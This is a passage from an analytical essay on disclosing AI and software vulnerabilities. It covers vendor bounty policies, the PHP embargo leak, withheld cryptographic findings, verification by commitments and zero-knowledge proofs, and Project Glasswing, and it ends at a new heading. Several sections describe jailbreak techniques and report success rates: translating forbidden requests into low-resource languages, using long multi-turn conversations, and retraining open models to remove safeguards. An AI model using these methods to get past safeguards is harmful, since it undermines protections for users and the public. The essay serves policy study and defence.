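A vendor has to accept that something is wrong before it can repair it. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) collected the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products, from makers of large models to sellers of data science tools. Of these companies, 36% had no public channel for reporting a vulnerability, not even an email address. Another 40% paid for valid reports, 16% accepted them without payment, and the rest gave only a contact address.

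Only 18% of all the companies mentioned AI risks. Among makers of AI models, 48% mentioned AI and just 8% lacked a disclosure channel, while 68% of companies selling data science and machine learning platforms lacked one.

The policies that did mention AI disagreed about what to accept. Piao and colleagues counted how many explicitly included or excluded each kind of problem:

| Problem | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
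|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements that a model makes up) | 1 | 6 |

Although the numbers are small, it is fairly clear that companies accept reports of problems that resemble ordinary security failures or threaten their own property, and often turn away reports about what a model says. A company may still fix a problem that its policy doesn't mention. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run code, although its policy doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities.

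Google excludes jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session and partly because a complete fix may be impossible. OpenAI has argued that problems with a model's behaviour "cannot be fixed directly" and so don't suit a programme that pays for individual bugs. Meta excludes results that nobody can reproduce reliably. Other companies regard the behaviour as normal for a language model or see no measurable effect on security.

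Some of these reasons are better than others. If a user coaxes a chatbot into writing something rude, it may harm nobody else, and a company that paid for every example would soon run out of money and staff. Piao and colleagues compare the chatbot to a spell-checker, which nobody expects to stop working on an abusive letter. But AI companies, unlike the makers of spell-checkers, advertise safeguards against abuse. The argument that only the user's own session is affected also fails if the user then uses the answer to defraud someone else.

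A problem that is hard to fix can still be worth reporting. Eight of the vendors, including OpenAI, excluded AI problems from their main bounty programmes but gave another address for reporting them, without a reward. Anthropic has gone further and paid for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of forbidden request.

Even a vendor that accepts such reports may dispute a particular one. Cattell and colleagues note that a vendor could dismiss a valid report by claiming that the system works within its normal error rate and withholding the data that would settle the matter. An unfair report could also damage trust in a model that works well. They propose that companies state in advance what each model is for and where its limits lie, and that an independent panel decide disputed cases. A panel would help most with claims of bias, where the two sides often disagree about both what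 the model did and what it should do. Somebody would have to pay for the panel, and companies would have to show it evidence they now keep private.

### One flaw and many vendors

A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on its rivals' models and on the many products built on them. Piao and colleagues describe the confusion this causes. Someone who finds a flaw in a travel company's chatbot may not know which company made the underlying model, and the travel company may be unable to change that model. They recommend that companies that build on others' models either pass on the reports they receive or tell finders where to send them.

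Ordinary software has a similar problem. In 2026 the researchers who found a Linux vulnerability called Copy Fail told the kernel's developers but not the companies that package Linux for customers, according to Red Hat, one of those companies. But Linux has well-known mailing lists and coordinators who can fill such gaps. When Longpre and colleagues spoke to AI researchers, they found that the researchers often didn't know CERT/CC would take their reports.

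Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting problems with AI, run by companies, security organisations and public incident databases. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Three systems let people report anonymously, and eight passed reports on to other organisations in some form. The systems categorised harms differently, so a finder who had completed one form had to start again with the next. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had published the problem or was about to, which is one of the first things a vendor needs to know.

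Most of the forms also lacked guidance on illegal material. If a model produces sexual images of children, for example, a finder who saves one as evidence may be committing a crime.

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a shared system for reporting AI flaws, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. It begins with three questions: whether the flaw has already harmed anyone, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves the sexual abuse of children. The answers determine which questions follow. The person reporting the flaw must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. They can then download the report or have the system send it to any of dozens of developers, coordinators and databases. If the report involves child abuse material, the system bypasses the normal process and shows them how to contact the right authorities.

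This would save the university team in the invented case from filling in five forms, but it wouldn't oblige any of the five companies to reply. Longpre and colleagues had tested early versions with security researchers, but hadn't yet measured whether finders report more flaws or companies repair them faster. They warn that large companies can connect their systems to FLARE-AI more easily than small ones can. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, but every extra recipient is another place from which a report can leak.

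### Transluce's two kinds of flaw

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, from August 2026, avoids applying one rule to everything. Transluce, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, distinguishes security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. A security vulnerability must be reproducible and meet three further conditions:

- It is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
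- Malicious people could use it to cause real harm soon, and it would give them meaningful help.
- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Transluce generally tells the developer about security vulnerabilities first. It then publishes within 60 days, unless it agrees on a longer period with a developer that is trying in good faith to fix the problem. It may also warn other developers whose models could have the same weakness.

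For behavioural flaws, such as flattery, manipulation, hate speech and harmful responses to people in mental distress, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer first. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it during the waiting period, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public in the meantime. If a chatbot encourages users' delusions, for example, an attacker gains little from knowing about it, but a family choosing a chatbot could use the information immediately, so a two-month delay would mainly protect the company's sales.

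A universal jailbreak is harder to classify. Transluce names it as an example of a security vulnerability, because people could use it to get help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. But if a Transluce researcher found one that defeated every defence tried against it, it would clearly meet the definition's first two conditions and fail the third, because no specific fix would exist. A strict reading would then make the jailbreak a behavioural flaw, and Transluce would have no default duty to warn anyone before publishing. That would be odd, because the jailbreak is more dangerous than one that a company could fix.

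The policy does let Transluce withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, and it mentions open-weight models and other systems that nobody can feasibly patch. Transluce could therefore warn the developers and publish the fact that such a jailbreak exists, but withhold the prompts. However, this relies on an exception to correct the definition. It would be simpler to drop the third condition when deciding whether to give advance notice, and use it only to decide how long to wait and what to publish. An outsider also can't easily tell whether a fix is feasible without asking the company, which already means telling it about the flaw.

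Transluce's rule is more useful for the second question finders face: when does a vendor lose its claim to a warning? Transluce may give no warning to developers that have repeatedly retaliated against researchers or that have no reasonable policy protecting them. This gives companies a reason to treat researchers well, but if Transluce withheld a warning about a dangerous vulnerability, some of the harm would fall on the company's users.

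### The PHP embargo of October 2026

People besides the finder and the vendor often have to keep an embargo too, and each additional person makes it harder to keep. In October 2026, an embargo failed for two vulnerabilities in PHP, which many websites use. The PHP Foundation explains in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) that the vulnerabilities let an attacker run code on a server without logging in, under certain conditions.

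*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that one of the bugs dates back to a security audit in 2024, when nobody knew how to exploit it to run code. Every possible fix had drawbacks, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many third-party add-ons. PHP's security team, which made decisions by consensus, couldn't agree on a fix and stopped and restarted the work over many months. A review by AI companies in August 2026 made the matter urgent. A fixed deadline in 2024 might have forced the team to choose, but it might also have led to a bad fix for a problem that looked minor.

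Organisations that distribute PHP then prepared to release the fix together. The usual argument for this approach, given in Red Hat's *The hidden costs of embargoes* (2015), is that it minimises the time in which attackers know about a problem. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) quotes Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, as saying that close to 100 vendors took part. If each of 100 participants independently had a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

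Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, reported that news of the vulnerabilities got out a day early. The PHP team moved the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. A forum user later admitted to breaking the embargo without knowing about the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

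Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-built software, didn't wait and published repaired versions of PHP at 07:41 that morning. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that other security companies in the group had confirmed attacks, that much about the repair was already public, and that Chainguard had found one of the problems in a night with an AI model and a basic prompt. Adermann answered that people had only been probing and that nobody had confirmed a working exploit. Lorenc said he had told the group at once, but Adermann said nobody had contacted the PHP team.

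Barnes sides with the PHP team, arguing that somebody is always probing, so no embargo could survive if probing were enough to end it. Barnes also argues that Chainguard gained only six hours, at the expense of everyone who had waited. The second point is persuasive. Anyone could download Chainguard's versions, but most people get PHP from another supplier and still had nothing to install, while attackers could compare the repaired version with the old one to look for the flaw.

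The first point is weaker. Random probing of websites is normal, but attempts to use a secret vulnerability suggest that someone outside the group already knows about it. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded one such attempt four days before the patches, and therefore before the leak. The attempt may have failed, which would fit Adermann's account. It was still a good reason for the group to discuss releasing early, but Chainguard was wrong to decide for everyone. A group of that size needs to agree beforehand on what evidence would end the embargo and who will judge it, as do AI companies that share a jailbreak report.

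The embargo did some good despite the leak. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October but mass activity to shortly after the patch's release, so most attackers seem not to have known about the flaw until a patch was available. That didn't help people who couldn't install it quickly, and companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day.

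### Whether confidential reports still deserve special treatment

Some maintainers now doubt that embargoes are worth this trouble. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argues that maintainers used to owe finders a quick reply and public credit because finders gave them two scarce things: an insight the maintainers lacked, and silence while they acted on it. Valsorda, who used to lead the Go programming language's security team, taught new members to treat such reports differently from ordinary complaints.

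Valsorda thinks AI has removed both reasons. Maintainers can run a model on their own code and get much the same list of problems, and attackers can do the same without waiting for publication. The hard part is working out which problems are real, and a stranger's report doesn't help with that unless the maintainer already trusts the sender. Valsorda therefore thinks maintainers should spend their time on checking, fast repair and prevention. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had just closed their reporting channels for a month. Valsorda at first thought this went too far, but a few days later could find no argument against it.

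Chainguard's discovery is evidence for this view, since it took one night and little skill, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because one of the original finders had told the company that day that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard therefore knew where to point its model, much as a rumour had helped Madhavapeddy's agents. Most attackers also did not find the PHP vulnerabilities on their own, if Arghire's account of the timing is right. Confidentiality still had some value in October 2026, four months after Valsorda wrote.

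Insight hasn't become equally easy for everyone to get either. Valsorda concedes that not everybody can run the best models yet, but expects open models to catch up within one to three months. Even with equal access, different models may find different problems, as Echo's three-model comparison suggested. A finder who has confirmed a problem and written a patch has also done some of the checking that Valsorda considers the bottleneck. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, objects more broadly on behalf of Red Hat that the speed of AI can't replace a process built on people and trust. Valsorda might accept that for finders a maintainer knows, since Valsorda's argument is mainly about strangers.

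Valsorda is more persuasive about what maintainers owe the sender of a report than about what they owe users. Maintainers don't owe a personal reply to an unconfirmed report that any model could have produced. But a project that ignores all reports for a month will also miss the occasional one that describes an attack already under way, so if it closes its main channel, it should keep another way to report such attacks.

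The argument also applies less well to flaws in AI models than to bugs in code. A company can run automated attacks on its own chatbot, and may find most jailbreaks that way. It is much less likely to discover that the chatbot gives worse medical advice to speakers of a language nobody on its staff knows. Reports of such flaws still give the vendor new information, although there may be little reason to keep them confidential.

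## Withholding a finding and proving it without revealing it

Unlike an embargo, withholding a finding has no end date, usually because nobody can say when publication would be safe. Other people have to take the finder's word that the danger is real and that withholding is the right response.

### What a finder can hold back

Someone who finds a weakness can decide separately whether to disclose its existence, the affected system, the method of attack and the working code.

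| What the finder withholds | Cost in trust | Cost in defence |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Others must rebuild the attack before they can test the claim | Defenders can't easily check whether their repair works |
| Method | Outsiders depend on whoever has seen it | Nobody else can improve the repair or look for the same weakness in related systems |
| Target | Outsiders can't tell what evidence would disprove the claim | Users don't know whether the weakness affects them |
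| Existence | None at first, but a great deal if the secret comes out | Users take no precautions |

Disclosing one part of a finding often reveals another. Someone who knows the target can search for the method, as Madhavapeddy's AI agents did, and advice to users may reveal the target. A finder who used AI also has to decide whether to describe how the model searched, since others could run the same search on other systems.

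### HAWK, where Anthropic published everything

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to show that a message comes from its supposed sender. Its designers had entered it in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for signatures that would withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. For a small version of HAWK, the expected work needed to recover a key fell by a factor of about 67 million, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as intended, and short keys were much of HAWK's appeal.

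Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the result in June, gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and consulted academics about whether it was correct. On 28 July it published the full method with demonstration code. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

No product used HAWK, so withholding the attack would have protected nobody, and NIST might have kept considering a scheme that was weaker than it looked. Publication also made the claim easy to test. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone can run the code for a complete attack and see whether it recovers keys.

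Anthropic's other result that day was much harder to check. It sped up an attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, but the attack still requires far too much computation to carry out. Claude developed it in about a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. If Anthropic had withheld the method, outsiders could neither have run the attack nor read how it works.

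Anthropic ended its July post by asking what researchers should do if a model found a weakness that immediately affected systems in use. By December, part of that scenario had happened.

### The December 2026 warning, which named no target

On 2 December 2026, three US bodies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. One was the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects classified networks. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA still urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

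Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

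The companies had first consulted the US government on what to disclose and when. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) then learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer, but he did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery. Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, also received a briefing. This raises a question of fairness to everyone who did not.

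Engineers tried to work out the target. On the day of the warning, Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared the agency's new advice with its standing recommendations and inferred that a common family of algorithms, 256-bit elliptic curves, was probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. The official advice had therefore either given away the target within a day or sent engineers after the wrong one. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that Cloudflare's chief executive told people to assume that RSA, another widely used algorithm, was affected too, while a former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the warning.

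Anthropic had published separate research on the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards on 30 November, and the timing led many people to confuse it with the withheld finding. NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it had assessed the results Anthropic had reported and remained confident in those standards. Soghoian thinks this response referred only to the published research. If so, NIST, which is responsible for civilian standards, had not addressed the weaknesses that worried people. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, blames the missing details for increasingly dire speculation about banks and the internet.

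Bitcoin, whose owners authorise payments with digital signatures, lost about 13% on 3 December and fell as low as $50,926. An analyst quoted in Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026) thought fears about cryptography explained a significant part of the selling. By early 5 December the price was below $41,000, about half its level on 4 November, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026). The companies' statement later that day brought only a brief recovery, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

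The warning can't explain the whole fall, because much of it came earlier. Those figures imply that the price had already fallen from roughly $82,000 in early November to $58,000 just before the 13% drop. The National's *Bitcoin hits 34-month low after AI encryption call* (2026) mentions a recent $6.3 billion breach of Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Still, bitcoin holders couldn't tell from the official statements whether its signatures relied on one of the weakened algorithms. Naming the algorithms might have reassured them or caused a worse crash.

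The companies had a good reason to withhold the method. Replacing an algorithm takes far longer than patching a program. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, and Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. In the earlier model of immediate publication, such a long repair time favours secrecy unless others are likely to find the weakness soon. Others might, since two companies have already made such discoveries separately, although they have not said whether they found the same weakness. The companies also point out that other countries have AI laboratories.

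Publication could still do harm after the switch is complete. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now to read later, and a new algorithm cannot protect messages already recorded. No publication date is therefore obviously safe, but the companies could at least name dates on which they will reconsider, and say what would lead them to publish.

Withholding a result is different from stopping the research. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carried the Reuters story, says the agency was considering security clearances for such work and a right to see significant findings first. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA has disputed the reports of a pause. Soghoian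 told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work that American ones could not. If so, a pause would deprive defenders of the head start that secrecy is supposed to give them.

### Managed access to protein data

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether an order could help someone produce a toxin or a dangerous virus. Wittmann and colleagues tested this software in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025). They found that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that the software often missed them. The team made none of the redesigned proteins, so nobody knows how many would be harmful.

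Wittmann and colleagues first treated the problem much like a software vulnerability. They worked privately with makers of screening software, who improved their products before the paper appeared. The improved software caught an average of about 97% of the designs the team considered most likely to work. Because some still got through, publishing the full set would have given attackers a list of designs to try.

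The paper therefore reports the weakness, the kind of system affected and the overall results, but the sensitive data and code are under managed access. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, handles the requests. Access works as follows:

1. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and how they intend to use the material.
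2. Biosecurity experts judge whether the applicant is legitimate and the purpose justifies access.
3. IBBIS releases material by level of hazard, so someone who needs only the less dangerous data does not receive the rest.
4. Approved users sign an agreement that restricts what they may do with the material and forbids them to pass it on.

The arrangement also allows for later release if the danger passes, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue.

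This lets qualified outsiders check the claim, which the December announcement did not. The approach suits a problem with few defenders, because the team could work directly with the companies that make the software. However, each approval adds some risk. A contract lets IBBIS penalise someone who passes on a file, but nobody can recall the copies.

### Checking a result that nobody will publish

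A public agency can vouch for a withheld result, as the NCSC did. The agency's word is good evidence that a weakness exists, because it has experts who can judge an attack and it would lose credibility by confirming a false one. But Whitehouse did not say whether British experts had tested the attack themselves or relied on their American colleagues. An agency that breaks codes may also have its own reasons for silence. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses. A British official called the discovery new, but the NSA could still have known.

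Independent experts could review the result under a confidentiality agreement. Besides checking whether the attack works, they can assess how much it costs, which systems it threatens and whether the proposed repair is adequate. To persuade outsiders, the company should name the reviewers, say who paid them and let them publish their conclusions without its approval. Soghoian understands that the people who know about the December findings are sworn to secrecy and could lose access to further information if they spoke out. Reviewers bound by those terms can advise the government, but they can't reassure anyone else.

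A cryptographic commitment takes less work, though it shows less. The finder writes up the result, adds some random text, and runs the file through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters. The finder publishes the string and keeps the file private. Nobody can work out the contents from the string, and the finder can't later substitute another file, because that would produce a different string. Robert Hooke did something similar in 1676, when he published his law of springs as an anagram and explained it two years later. A commitment shows that this exact document existed when the finder published the string. The document could still be wrong, and nobody can check it until the finder releases it.

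If an attack is fast enough to run, the finder can prove it works by accepting a challenge. An outsider creates a new key, keeps it secret and gives the finder only what a real attacker would have. If the finder returns the key, the attack works, and the outsider has learned nothing about the method. Anthropic's researchers used this kind of test on another of Claude's attacks, choosing a random key for a weakened cipher and checking whether the attack recovered it. But the test can't confirm an attack that would take a thousand years, even if everyone had believed that breaking the algorithm would take a billion. The finder could demonstrate such an attack on a smaller version of the algorithm, but experts would then have to judge whether the result carries over to the full one.

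A zero-knowledge proof goes further, by convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing why. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind person holds a red ball and a green ball that look the same to them, and a friend claims that the balls differ. The holder hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and the friend says whether they were swapped. If the friend is bluffing, they have a one-in-two chance of being right each time, and less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the holder is almost certain that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff invented such proofs in the 1980s. Anthropic and OpenAI cite Goldwasser in their joint statement for the view that slowing research won't stop adversaries.

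In *Cheesecloth* (2023), Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues applied the idea to software. Their system lets someone prove that a particular program has a vulnerability without revealing the input that triggers it, so a vendor could no longer dismiss the report as theoretical. They tested the system on known vulnerabilities, including Heartbleed.

The proof establishes only the exact statement the finder chose to prove. Green makes a similar point about computer-checked mathematics, where experts still have to judge whether the formal statement means what people think it means. It is fairly simple to state that a program reads memory it shouldn't, but much harder to define mathematically what counts as a harmful chatbot answer. A finder might therefore prove that a prompt defeats one automatic filter while people still disagree about whether the answer is dangerous.

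A public challenge or a proof of this kind also normally requires the finder to name the target, which Anthropic and OpenAI refused to do. They could have published a commitment and let named experts outside the government review the findings. The reviewers could then have publicly answered the most urgent question, how serious the weaknesses were, without identifying the algorithm. Engineers would still have had to guess what to replace first.

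### When one team's misjudgement is enough

All of this assumes the finding stays private. If several teams have it, any one of them can publish, however carefully the others have considered the risks. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analysed this kind of problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

Suppose ten teams find the same attack, publishing it would do more harm than good, and each team independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging publication safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. This can happen without any team being especially careless, because the team that publishes is the one that most underestimates the danger.

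The calculation assumes that the teams make their mistakes independently. If all ten rely on the same adviser, they may all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of publication could be as low as 10%. Teams that read the same papers and talk to the same people probably fall somewhere in between.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that teams in this position should lean towards conformity. The teams can share their evidence before anyone acts. If they can't talk, a team that wants to publish should ask why others with the same finding have stayed silent, and treat that silence as evidence that publishing may be a mistake. They can also agree to follow a vote or an institution's decision. Requiring at least six of the ten teams to support publication would reduce the chance of wrongly publishing from 65% to about 0.015%.

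The same rule can suppress a warning that people need. Suppose instead that publication would be right, perhaps because a vendor is hiding a serious danger, and that each team has a 40% chance of recognising this. A warning is almost certain to appear if any team may publish, but appears only about 17% of the time if six must agree. The group may also have reasons to prefer silence that are unrelated to safety. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the US government before they spoke, which protects against one company's mistake. But outsiders can't tell whether the government's advice served public safety or the NSA's interest in reading other people's messages.

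Teams could reduce the conflict by requiring wide agreement before anyone publishes a method or code, while letting any team announce on its own that a weakness exists and how serious it is. A team that withholds a method can still publish it later, but publication can't be undone. Even a warning that leaves out the method can do damage, as bitcoin's fall suggests, so a team planning to issue one alone should first have someone outside the group check its claim about severity.

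## Fairness in who bears the risks and who is protected first

Anthropic and OpenAI kept the details of the December 2026 cryptographic weaknesses from the public, but Cloudflare was briefed. Its customers may be safer than those of a smaller competitor that wasn't. People's exposure to risk also depends on whose systems researchers choose to study and whom companies and governments choose to protect first. Somebody also has to check the findings, write the repairs and read whatever the models produce. If researchers break a tool that people use to protect themselves, those people may suffer most of the harm.

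### Whose languages and bodies researchers test

Lent and colleagues surveyed 80 papers on language security and found that 97% included English. Only one paper, on Tibetan, dealt with a truly low-resource language, meaning one with little text for an AI model to learn from. Most research in the field comes from institutions in Asia, so the focus on English isn't simply a result of researchers studying their own language.

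Lent and colleagues argue that developers' neglect of some languages endangers everyone. A model that handled Swahili badly used to be a problem mainly for Swahili speakers. Then attackers learned to translate forbidden requests into languages that developers had barely tested, and could use the answers against anyone. The literature review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites an experiment in which translation into such languages defeated GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for languages with plenty of training text.

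The leading developers have since closed most of that gap. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) repeated a well-known multilingual test on 13 newer models. The models gave unsafe answers to 24.5% of harmful requests in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and to 22.2% in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, a difference that could be due to chance. A few models did much worse in the first group of languages, by 17.4 percentage points for the small model Llama 3.1-8B and 8.8 for Mistral Large 3. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested older models and found that translating a single request now rarely gets past the safeguards, but longer conversations often do, in both African languages and English.

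The danger to everyone therefore now comes mostly from weaker models. Attackers can choose their model as well as their language, so one careless developer can put everyone at risk. But someone who is content with a small downloadable model can often retrain it to remove the safeguards, and then doesn't need to get around them by writing in Swahili.

Speakers of neglected languages have a stronger claim to protection for their own sake. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) examined 20 datasets that developers can use to train or test safeguards in Hausa, Swahili and French. Some material that its makers described as written by native speakers had been machine-translated from English. The datasets had no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili. In one project that used the same process for both languages,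 the Swahili translations met the project's own quality threshold but the Hausa translations did not.

The audit shows that a developer relying on these collections might not notice if chatbots gave Hausa speakers more dangerous answers, though it doesn't show that they do. Onuoha and colleagues also suggest that the shortage of data helps explain why long conversations still get past safeguards in African languages, but the same method works in English, which has far more data. Their recommendation that developers report the evidence for each language separately is more useful, because a company that claims to have tested its model in 14 languages may have checked one of them with a few hundred translated prompts and a single reviewer.

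### Asking a community for permission

More testing in neglected languages raises a problem of consent. Security researchers don't usually ask anyone's permission to attack software on their own computers, but researchers who work on minority languages increasingly seek the agreement of the people who speak them. Lent and colleagues think there are good reasons for both customs. A team that uses a language only to break a model may treat the people who speak it as experimental material, and many of these communities already have cause to distrust outsiders. But if the team waits for consent, criminals may attack the speakers in the meantime.

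They recommend that researchers engage with the community and seek its consent, but don't say how long to wait for consent or who can give it. No organisation can speak for all Swahili speakers, for example. The case for moving quickly has also weakened since they wrote, at least for the leading models, because simple translation attacks no longer work well on them.

The team can avoid much of the conflict by treating testing and publication separately. It can hire speakers of the language, test a downloaded model immediately and warn the vendor privately without exposing the community to new attackers. It can then ask community groups about publication, where their knowledge matters most. The Tibetan paper, for example, described a way to alter syllables so that a model misreads the text. Such a method might help people get past censorship, or help censors improve their software, and Tibetan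 speakers can judge that risk better than a security team.

### Seven tests on very few people

Some attacks work only if they suit the body of the person using them. Researchers have designed hats, glasses and clothing that stop a camera system from recognising a face or detecting a person. In *Ethical Testing in the Real World*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2020) examined seven papers on such designs. In six of them, between one and ten people had tried the design, often the researchers themselves or their friends and colleagues. The seventh did not give the number. Only one paper reported the participants' race, and none discussed how the researchers had obtained consent.

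These details matter because skin colour, height or the way a shirt hangs might change the result, and a test on one participant can't show whether they do. The press nevertheless wrote enthusiastically about an "invisibility cloak" and an "invisible mask" that had each been physically tested on one person. Several of the researchers who wrote the critique had heard from activists who wanted to use such methods in dangerous situations. If a design fails, the researcher still has a publication, but a protester whom the police are looking for may go to prison.

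Albert and colleagues chose their seven papers partly for press coverage, so the sample may not represent the field. They want future tests to include the people whom governments and companies watch most closely, such as Black people, transgender people and sex workers. This would bring more of the benefit to those who need it, but it would also ask more of people who already have reason to avoid cameras. They concede that a team without experience of such work could harm its participants, and look to ethics review boards to prevent this. A team that can't safely recruit a wider group can still state whom it tested the design on and stop calling the result practical.

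### Project Glasswing and the case for starting with popular software

In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic kept the model from public release and gave selected organisations early access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could look for flaws in their own software before attackers had anything similar. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* names 11 members, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

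The argument for protecting widely used software first is that one repair protects everyone who uses it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, describes a vulnerability in wolfSSL, a cryptography library in billions of devices. An attacker could have used it to run a fake banking website that looked genuine. The developers fixed it, which protected people who had never heard of Glasswing. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser. Within a month, Glasswing's partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical.

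Anthropic couldn't have given everyone the same head start, because a model open to all defenders would have been open to attackers as well. It also expected the head start to be short, predicting in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. With so little time, it makes sense to start with the repairs that each protect the most people.

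In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and health care. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

An organisation outside the programme can object that it also runs less popular software. A hospital gains from a safer browser, but nobody at Microsoft will look for flaws in the booking system that a local contractor wrote for the hospital. Setting priorities by the number of people affected also disadvantages small countries. Software that serves a country of five million can never put 100 million people at risk, even if the country could not function without it. Each decision to help the larger group first may be reasonable, but the same places will have to wait every time.

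Some partners also gained advantages they did not have to share. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two early members, sell security products, and their smaller competitors had to wait. One partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, which helped the bank and its customer but not the customers of banks outside the programme. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need such tools. After the June expansion, about 200 organisations had access, at most one in a thousand of those expected to need it.

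The argument for putting makers of popular software first is persuasive when a company's repairs reach other people. It is weaker when the company mainly protects itself, though a large bank's failure could also harm many outsiders. A fairer programme would publish its criteria, reserve places for regions and services that a head count would miss, and require partners to pass on repairs to any shared software they examine. It would also let organisations apply and appeal, because the company that owns the model currently decides who needs it.

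Access has widened since then. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its programme for verified security professionals and created three tiers of access. The same month, Anthropic offered open-source projects free, regular scans on request (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026).

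### Who gets a place on an embargo list

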